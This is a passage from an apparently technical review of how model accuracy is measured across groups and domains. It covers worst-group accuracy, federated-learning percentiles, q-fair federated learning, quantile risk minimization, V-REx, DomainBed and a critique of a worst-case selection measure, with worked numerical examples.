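Averaging can also hide losses. The researchers applied group DRO to income prediction in three US states, with these worst-group accuracies:

| | TabPFN | With group DRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
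| Arizona | 59.9 | 70.4 | +10.5 |
| Massachusetts | 77.0 | 70.9 | −6.1 |
| Michigan | 63.5 | 71.9 | +8.4 |
| **Average** | 66.8 | 71.1 | +4.3 |

The average rose by 4.3 points, but Massachusetts lost 6.1 points and its mean accuracy over groups fell from 83.0% to 80.0%. A model trained on Massachusetts data and tested in Michigan also dropped from 71.9% to 66.4% after adaptation, although the average over three such transfers between states rose by 4.2 points.

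Each state's figure is itself an average of the lowest group accuracy for each attribute. For example, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by sex could rise from 50% to 70% while the lowest among groups defined by race falls from 80% to 70%. The reported "worst" accuracy would then rise from 65% to 70%, even though some racial group would have lower accuracy than any had before. The measure is also computed for one attribute at a time, which can hide failures in combinations of attributes, as with the warfarin model.

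### Per-user accuracy in federated learning

Tenth-percentile accuracy comes from *federated learning*, in which users' data stay on their own devices. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, which the server averages. This process usually minimizes the average loss over all data points, so people who use their devices heavily influence the model most.

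Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) introduced accuracy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of devices as a standard measure in *LEAF*, a set of federated learning benchmarks. They also urged researchers to specify whether an average counts every device or every data point equally. *Towards Effective Device-Aware Federated Learning* (2019) reported LEAF's 10th and 90th percentiles alongside accuracy weighted by the size of each device's test set.

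Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, reported the variance of accuracy across devices and the accuracy on the worst and best tenth of devices. They borrowed the idea of fair allocation from wireless networks, where maximizing total traffic can leave some users with a poor connection. They call a model fairer if its accuracy is more uniform across devices. Since a useless model can be perfectly uniform, they looked for lower variance at a similar average accuracy.

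Their objective, *q-fair federated learning*, raises each device's loss to a power:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

$F_k$ is the loss on device $k$, $p_k$ is its ordinary weight and $w$ is the model's parameters. In the gradient, each device's weight is multiplied by $F_k^q$. With $q=0$, this is ordinary training. With $q=1$, a device with twice the loss gets twice the weight, and with a very large $q$, the device with the highest loss dominates the gradient.

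In one step, each selected device sends the server two quantities,

$$\Delta_k = F_k^q\, \nabla F_k, \qquad h_k = q F_k^{q-1}\lVert\nabla F_k\rVert^2 + L F_k^q,$$

and the server changes $w$ by $-\sum_k \Delta_k / \sum_k h_k$. The denominator adjusts the step size automatically. A developer finds a good learning rate once, for $q=0$, sets $L$ to its inverse and can then try other values of $q$ without tuning again. A faster version replaces the gradient with the change from a round of training on the device.

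Li and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent and variance in squared percentage points, for $q=0$ and then for the chosen $q$.

| | Devices | Chosen $q$ | Average (pooled) | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 100 | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
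| Tweets | 1,101 | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare roles | 31 | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

The clearest success is on the vehicle sensors, where the worst tenth gained 27 points and the best tenth lost less than 2. For the Shakespeare roles, where the model predicts the next letter of a character's lines, the changes in test scores are within the noise. On the training data, the best tenth fell from 79.7% to 71.2% while the worst tenth rose only from 46.4% to 48.0%, so most of the reduction in spread came from lowering the best tenth.

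Average accuracy hardly changed because Li and colleagues chose the value of $q$ that reduced variance most while keeping average accuracy within 1% of its original level. On the synthetic data, raising $q$ from 1 to 5 cut the variance further, from 472 to 369, but average accuracy fell from 79.0% to 67.2% and accuracy for the best tenth fell from 100% to 94.3%. Accuracy for the worst tenth did not improve (31.1% at $q = 1$ and 30.0% at $q = 5$).

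In a test that treated each of three kinds of clothing as a device, the gains and losses were more evenly matched. Accuracy on shirts rose from 66.0% to 74.7%, while accuracy on pullovers fell from 84.5% to 77.9% and on T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%.

Li and colleagues also tried giving every device equal weight, which trains for the macro average. On the synthetic data, this raised accuracy on the worst tenth of devices to 30.0%, almost as high as their own method did. On the vehicle sensors, it reached only 45.4%, compared with 69.9% for their method. The best results for the sensors came from training several models with different values of $q$ and letting each device use the one that did best on its own validation data. This raised the worst tenth to 70.0% and kept the best tenth at 95.8%.

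Small test sets exaggerate the spread in some of these results. In one control experiment, all 100 devices had the same data distribution, so any differences between them were due to chance. The worst tenth still scored 70.9% against an average of 89.2%, and setting $q=1$ didn't help. The Twitter accounts have about 53 tweets each, and only a tenth of those are used for testing. Even if every account had a true accuracy of 65%, testing on five tweets per account would produce a variance of about 455, so most of the remaining variance of 509 could be noise.

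The same problem affects percentiles. Koh and colleagues tested a model on Yelp reviews from new users, with 25 reviews per user. Its average accuracy was 71.5% and its tenth percentile was 56.0%. If every user had the same true accuracy, chance alone would have put the tenth percentile at 60.1%. Under the normal approximation used earlier for Amazon, the true tenth percentile is about 61%. Noise therefore lowers the measured tenth percentile by about 5 points on Yelp, compared with about 1 point on Amazon, which has 75 reviews per user.

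### Training for a percentile of domains

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that an average tolerates terrible domains, while the worst case leads to overcautious models. They treat the training and test domains as random draws from one larger population and minimize a percentile of the loss over that population:

$$\min_f\; F_f^{-1}(\alpha), \qquad F_f^{-1}(\alpha) = \inf\{t : \Pr(R_e(f) \le t) \ge \alpha\}.$$

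Here $R_e(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ in a randomly drawn domain $e$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the objective is the 90th-percentile loss across domains, the counterpart of tenth-percentile accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the loss in the worst domain.

One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the average loss $R_d$ in each training domain $d$.
2. Put a bell curve of width $h$ on each of these losses, and average the curves into a smooth distribution.
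3. Find the loss $t$ that has a fraction $\alpha$ of this distribution below it.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers $t$.

The smoothing allows for a new domain with a higher loss than any training domain, and it spreads the weight over several domains. If $h$ stays fixed, domain $d$'s weight is proportional to $\varphi((t-R_d)/h)$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve, so domains with losses near the chosen percentile count most. In practice $h$ depends on how far apart the losses are, which further pushes training toward equal losses. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's loss becomes the same in every domain as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

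They tested the method on iWildCam, with these losses over the 48 test cameras:

| | Mean | Easiest camera | Median | 90th percentile | Hardest camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.015 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.004 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.047 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the tail also reduced the mean loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be a biased sample or may be harder than the training cameras, either of which would favor a cautious model. The expected pattern, in which each setting does best at its own percentile, holds only at the top. The model trained with $\alpha=0.9$ has a lower median loss than the one trained for the median.

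The loss on the hardest camera falls from 5.25 to 3.55, but the practical gain is small. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the typical probability the model gives to the right species rises from about 0.5% to 3%. A large improvement in tail loss may therefore bring little improvement in tail accuracy.

On the OGB-MolPCBA molecule data, training with $\alpha=0.99$ cut the highest loss in any test domain from 16.04 to 7.16, while mean loss rose only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053. But each test domain contains a single molecule, so the highest loss is the loss on one molecule out of 43,793. The 90th percentile, a more reliable figure, fell from 0.13 to 0.11.

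DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, has only four to six domains per dataset, too few for a useful percentile. Average accuracy over five of its datasets was 64.1% for quantile risk minimization, 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL. The methods differed most on DomainNet, where quantile risk minimization and ERM both scored about 41% and group DRO scored 33.3%.

### Penalizing variance

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, put the variance directly into the objective. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

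$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \operatorname{Var}(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)),$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm computes every domain's average loss and then changes the parameters by

$$-\eta \sum_{e=1}^{m}\left[1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e - \bar R)\right]\nabla R_e ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar R$ the mean loss. The bracket is negative for any domain whose loss is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean. With two domains at losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and $\beta=20$, the weights are −1 and 3, so the step raises the loss in the better domain.

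Krueger and colleagues accept this effect, because making a model worse in its best domains can help it in new ones. Their main example is Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits are red or green, and the color predicts the label well in training but misleads in the test domain. A model that relied on a single cue would have the following accuracies:

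| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the training domains, a classifier that uses color has higher pooled, macro-average and worst-domain accuracy than one that uses shape, but the one that uses shape has a smaller spread. As expected, test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for an objective equivalent to group DRO, but 68.7% for V-REx. V-REx's training accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 87.4% for ERM, so here giving up accuracy in every training domain improved test accuracy.

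That success depends on favorable conditions. Krueger and colleagues mark some of the Colored MNIST results as using settings tuned on the test set. They also used DomainBed, which chose settings from the training domains alone and averaged accuracy over different test domains. In that comparison, V-REx scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. On three datasets of ordinary photos and drawings, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Eastwood and colleagues found that V-REx reached 71.6% on the original Colored MNIST test if training began with some ERM steps, but only 55.2% from a random start.

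The penalty also can't distinguish a domain that the model has learned badly from one that is inherently noisy. In simulations where the noise varied, V-REx did poorly and IRM succeeded. A hospital with an old, blurry scanner could cause the same problem, since the losses might be equal only if the model did worse on the other hospitals' scans.

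## Experiments with constructed domains

V-REx lowers accuracy in the training domains to try to raise it by more in new ones. Natural benchmarks contain only a handful of domains and lack the unseen ones needed to test whether low spread, a high average or a high minimum best predicts that an algorithm will work in new domains. Researchers can instead construct dozens of domains, train on a few and test on all of them.

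### Leaving one domain out

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) standardized leave-one-out testing with DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with three to six domains each. For each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set aside a fifth of the images from the other domains for validation. They then trained an algorithm with 20 random hyperparameter settings and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy.

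Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms, repeated the study three times and trained 58,000 models. ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy over the seven datasets. The best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.5%, while group DRO and V-REx fell below ERM at 64.8% and 65.6%. They conclude that no algorithm beats a well-tuned ERM by more than one point. In their own tables, however, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%) when they chose hyperparameters by holding out each training domain in turn.

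An average across domains can hide very low accuracy in one of them. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 71.7% and 72.9% in two domains but 10.0% in the third, where color is misleading. None of the 14 algorithms exceeded 10.5% in that domain, although a classifier that used only shape would score about 75% in all three.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that choosing a model by its average accuracy over held-out domains assumes that all domains come from one distribution and that the goal is expected accuracy under that distribution. *NICO++* describes leave-one-out testing as a compromise made because the number of domains is limited.

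### The worst error plus a gap

Hwang and colleagues aim for the worst case instead, the final model's highest error rate in any possible domain. To estimate it from $N$ observed domains, they take the $N$ leave-one-out error rates and combine the highest, $r_{\max}$, with the lowest, $r_{\min}$:

$$W = r_{\max} + \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{N-2} .$$

Lower values are better. The first term measures predictive power and the second measures stability across domains. They argue that either term alone can be misleading, as with the coin-tossing model and the color-based classifier in the earlier examples.

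Two theorems support the formula. Both concern a single fixed model and assume far more possible domains than observed ones. Let $L$ and $H$ be the model's lowest and highest error rates across all possible domains.

The first theorem assumes that the error rates are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $L$ and $H$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta^2$,

$$H = \frac{N+1}{N}\, r_{\max} + O\!\left(\frac{H-L}{N\delta}\right).$$

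The range $H-L$ appears only in the margin of error, which can have either sign, so the theorem doesn't justify adding the gap, but a short calculation from the same assumption does. On average, $r_{\max}$ falls short of $H$ by $(H-L)/(N+1)$, and the observed gap is $N-1$ times that shortfall. Adding $1/(N-1)$ of the gap to $r_{\max}$ therefore gives $H$ on average. $W$ gives the gap more weight, which for three domains is 1 instead of 1/2. If error rates range from 10% to 50% and a researcher observes four domains, $W$ averages 54%, above the 50% maximum.

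The second theorem assumes that $r_{\max}$ lies within $(H-L)/N$ of $H$, and $r_{\min}$ within the same distance of $L$. The observed gap must then be at least $(N-2)/N$ of the full range, and rearranging gives $H \le W$. The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumption, which already requires the observed domains to include one nearly as bad as the worst.

The theorems concern one fixed model, but leave-one-out testing evaluates $N$ models, none of which is the final one. Hwang and colleagues assume that an extra training domain never raises the worst error. This assumption links the tested models to the final one, but it doesn't justify combining error rates from different models.

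### Five datasets with a known worst case

Hwang and colleagues modified five existing datasets to measure the true worst case. The main modified dataset extends Colored MNIST from 3 domains to 101. In domain $e$, the color disagrees with the label in a fraction $e$ of the images, and $e$ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A model that uses only shape has an error rate of 25% in every domain, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A model that uses only color has an error rate of 100% in its worst domain.

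The algorithms train on a majority of domains with $e$ between 0.8 and 0.9 and a minority with $e$ between 0.1 and 0.2, where the color rule is reversed. Three ratios of majority to minority domains, each with one to four minority domains, make 12 configurations with 4 to 24 observed domains. Hwang and colleagues ran the 14 DomainBed algorithms on each configuration and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the true worst error. The correlation is 1 if a measure puts the algorithms in the correct order and −1 if it reverses them. In each cell below, the first figure is for $W$ and the second for the leave-one-out average.

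| Minority domains | Ratio 3:1 | Ratio 4:1 | Ratio 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.60 / −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.78 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.24 |

$W$ is ahead in every configuration. It does worst with a single minority domain, probably because when that domain is held out, the training data contains no evidence that color is unreliable, so all the algorithms fail on it alike.

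Two other datasets also have 101 domains, five of them observed. One contains tinted photos of cats and dogs, and the other adds colored lines to CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The last two datasets apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the four domains of PACS and of VLCS. Each has 64 domains, four or eight of them observed. The table gives mean correlations over all configurations and runs.

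| Dataset | $W$ | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Tinted cats and dogs | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 with lines | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Corrupted PACS | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Corrupted VLCS | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Corrupted PACS, one style unobserved | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The large differences come from the datasets with a planted color cue. On corrupted PACS and VLCS, $W$ has the higher correlation in all 12 runs, but its mean lead is only 0.06. In the last row, the observed domains omit one of the four PACS styles. This case is the closest to a hospital unlike any in the training data, and both measures predict much less well there.

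ERM's standing changes most on the colored digits. Its true worst error is much higher than the best algorithm's, and $W$ shows this gap, while their averages are almost equal. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this explains ERM's good results in DomainBed. But they used default hyperparameters, whereas DomainBed tuned every algorithm, and their comparison covers only the digits.

### How the design favors a worst-case measure

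Defining the truth by the worst case gives a worst-case measure an advantage. On the digits, the highest observed error alone predicts the truth better than $W$ does, with a mean correlation of 0.75. On one configuration of the cats and dogs, the gap alone does best (0.66, against 0.64 for $W$ and 0.56 for the worst error). $W$, which combines the two, clearly beats both only on CIFAR-10. Hwang and colleagues reasonably call $W$ the most robust of the three measures, but three datasets with similar planted cues are weak evidence for that.

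The definition also favors certain algorithms. In all 36 runs on the digits, the truly best algorithm was group DRO or V-REx. With results averaged over three runs, selecting by $W$ found the right algorithm in 9 of 12 configurations, while selecting by the average found it in one. Always choosing group DRO, regardless of the data, would have been right in 11.

The observed domains matter too. The theory assumes independent draws, but Hwang and colleagues chose the digit domains by hand. Four domains drawn uniformly would all fall in the two chosen bands about once in 600 tries. The effect is easy to calculate for the configuration with five majority domains and one minority domain, where the average did worst:

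| Error rate | Color only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 6 observed domains | 27.5% | 25% |
| $W$ over the 6 observed domains | 110% | 25% |
| True average over all 101 domains | 50% | 25% |
| True worst over all 101 domains | 100% | 25% |

The two models have nearly the same observed average, but their true averages differ by 25 points. The observed average failed here largely because five of the six domains came from one narrow band, and it would have looked much better with a random sample of domains. But real collections of hospitals or cameras are often lopsided in the same way, and a measure that gives more weight to the unusual domain is then useful, even if no theorem covers it.

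The second theorem's assumption fails on the cats and dogs data. A model that uses only color would have error rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50% in the five observed domains. The formula gives an upper limit of $50 + 45/3 = 65\%$ for the worst-domain error rate, but the true value is 100%.

### When the least accurate algorithm comes first

Because $W$ subtracts a share of the lowest error, it gets worse when the best domain improves, a fault it shares with the variance. Suppose a model has error rates of 40%, 30% and 20% at three hospitals. Then $W = 40 + 20 = 60$. If an engineer cuts the lowest rate to 5% and leaves the others unchanged, the average error falls from 30% to 25%, but $W$ rises to $40 + 35 = 75$. With three domains the gap has its full weight of 1, so $W$ rises by one point for each point the lowest error falls. The formula is undefined for two domains because it divides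 by zero.

Real results show the same fault. On Colored MNIST in DomainBed, ARM is more accurate than ERM in all three domains (82.0%, 76.5% and 10.2%, against 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%). Yet ARM has the worse $W$, at 161.6 against 152.9 for ERM. This penalty makes some sense, since an accuracy above 75% requires using color. But the formula applies it to every improvement in the best domain, including one that comes from recognizing shapes better.

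DomainNet gives a worse example. MMD, which aligns the distributions of a network's internal features across domains, had the lowest accuracy of the 14 algorithms in every one of the six domains. Its average was 23.4%, compared with 40.9% for ERM. The published accuracies give these scores:

| | Worst domain | Best domain | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 8.7% | 32.7% | 97.3 |
| MLDG (second by $W$) | 13.4% | 59.6% | 98.2 |
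| ERM | 12.2% | 59.6% | 99.7 |

MMD ranks first on $W$ because its collapse in the easier domains narrows its gap, while the worst error varies little between algorithms because they all do badly on quickdraw, a set of rough sketches. MMD's standard errors of up to 14 points suggest that at least one of its three runs failed, which would have improved its score on $W$.

Rescoring the five DomainBed datasets of photos and drawings changes ERM's rank among the 14 algorithms as follows:

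| | Average | Worst domain | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 7 (tied) | 9 (tied) | 8 |
| PACS | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OfficeHome | 5 | 9 (tied) | 10 |
| TerraIncognita | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| DomainNet | 3 | 6 (tied) | 12 |

ERM drops on most of the datasets, but many of the differences could be noise. On TerraIncognita, ERM's worst-domain accuracy has a standard error of 3.9 points, and the worst-domain accuracies of all 14 algorithms span only 6.5 points.

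Noise also inflates both terms of $W$. If four domains each have a true error rate of 20% and 50 test images, $W$ averages about 32%.

### Predicting an average or a percentile instead

Suppose the quantity to be estimated were the average error over unseen domains. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, describes a line of theory in which this average is the target and is estimated from a finite sample of domains. If the observed domains are a random sample, the leave-one-out average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error in a new domain for a model trained on $N-1$ domains. $W$ would overestimate this error, more so for algorithms whose error varies widely across domains, so it could rank algorithms wrongly.

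An invented example shows what changes. Model P has an error rate of 10% in nine out of ten domains and 60% in the tenth. Model Q has 25% everywhere. P is better on average (15%) and Q is better in the worst case. A researcher tests both in four random domains:

| | Chance that the measure picks P | Chance that it picks Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95% | 5% |
| $W$ | 66% | 34% |

The average is clearly the better guide to average accuracy. For worst-case accuracy, $W$ is better but still wrong two-thirds of the time. Four random domains usually include none of the bad ones, and no formula can detect a failure that doesn't appear in the sample.

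The observed worst case supports a weaker prediction. For a fixed model and $N$ randomly drawn domains, the chance that the next domain drawn is worse than all of them is at most $1/(N+1)$, whatever the distribution. That is 20% with four domains and 4% with 24. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) uses the variance to turn a bound on the average error into one that holds for most unseen domains. For example, if error rates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points, a standard inequality of this type implies that at most a tenth of domains can exceed 35%. The variance is therefore useful alongside the average, although four domains are too few to estimate it well.

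Eastwood and colleagues measure performance across domains by a percentile, and they also tested this approach on constructed data. They generated 1,000 domains for a regression with two inputs. One input is a stable cause of the outcome, and the other is an effect of the outcome whose noise varies between domains. Because they set the distribution of that noise, they knew the true percentiles of the loss. Each model did best at the percentile it was trained for, but the estimated percentiles became less accurate with fewer domains. In response to DomainBed, they argue that progress was "invisible through the lens of average performance", although they report their own DomainBed results as averages.

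### Later tests

No one seems to have replied directly to Hwang and colleagues or repeated their experiment, but later work bears on the DomainBed average. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) reports each algorithm's mean rank over the seven datasets alongside its average accuracy. With hyperparameters chosen on the test domains, ERM has a higher average accuracy than group DRO (68.7% against 67.9%) but a worse mean rank (12.3 against 11.7). Group DRO's lower average accuracy comes entirely from DomainNet, where it trails ERM by 7.9 points.

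*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides the DomainBed images by how well they match what a network learned in pretraining. On poorly matched images, specialized methods beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by up to 10%. One of these methods, CLIPood, scores 78.1% overall but 57.1% on the poorly matched images. An average over art, cartoons and photos doesn't show this weakness.

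*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on PACS, including DynMoE and ERM. DynMoE has the higher average accuracy, at 85.2% compared with 83.8% for ERM. In each method's worst domain, however, ERM scores 76.0% and DynMoE 71.7%, and $W$ also favors ERM. PACS has only four domains, so there is no way to check which method would do better on a fifth style.

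Theorists have studied how far observed domains can support predictions about new ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies the number of domains needed when they are drawn at random. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) instead let an adversary choose the domains. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool built at large research hospitals for use in rural areas. If all the observed populations are identical and the new one is very different, the data offer no basis for a guarantee. Dwork and her colleagues therefore require only that a model do nearly as well in the new domain as the worst classifier that fits the observed ones.

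A classifier needs far fewer labeled examples if it may fail in a few of the observed domains. When it must succeed in all $k$ of them, the number of examples must grow in proportion to $k$ in the hardest cases. If it may fail in a fraction $\gamma$ of the domains, the number grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$ instead, up to logarithmic factors. With 200 hospitals and an allowance of 5%, that reduces the number of examples by a factor of about ten. This result is about training data, but it parallels the choice between reporting the minimum accuracy across domains and a low percentile.

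Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a small labeled sample from the new domain does not reduce the amount of data needed from the other domains. Such a sample is still useful for testing a finished model. With 500 labeled images, a rural clinic could measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 3.5 points, without assuming anything about how similar it is to the research hospitals.
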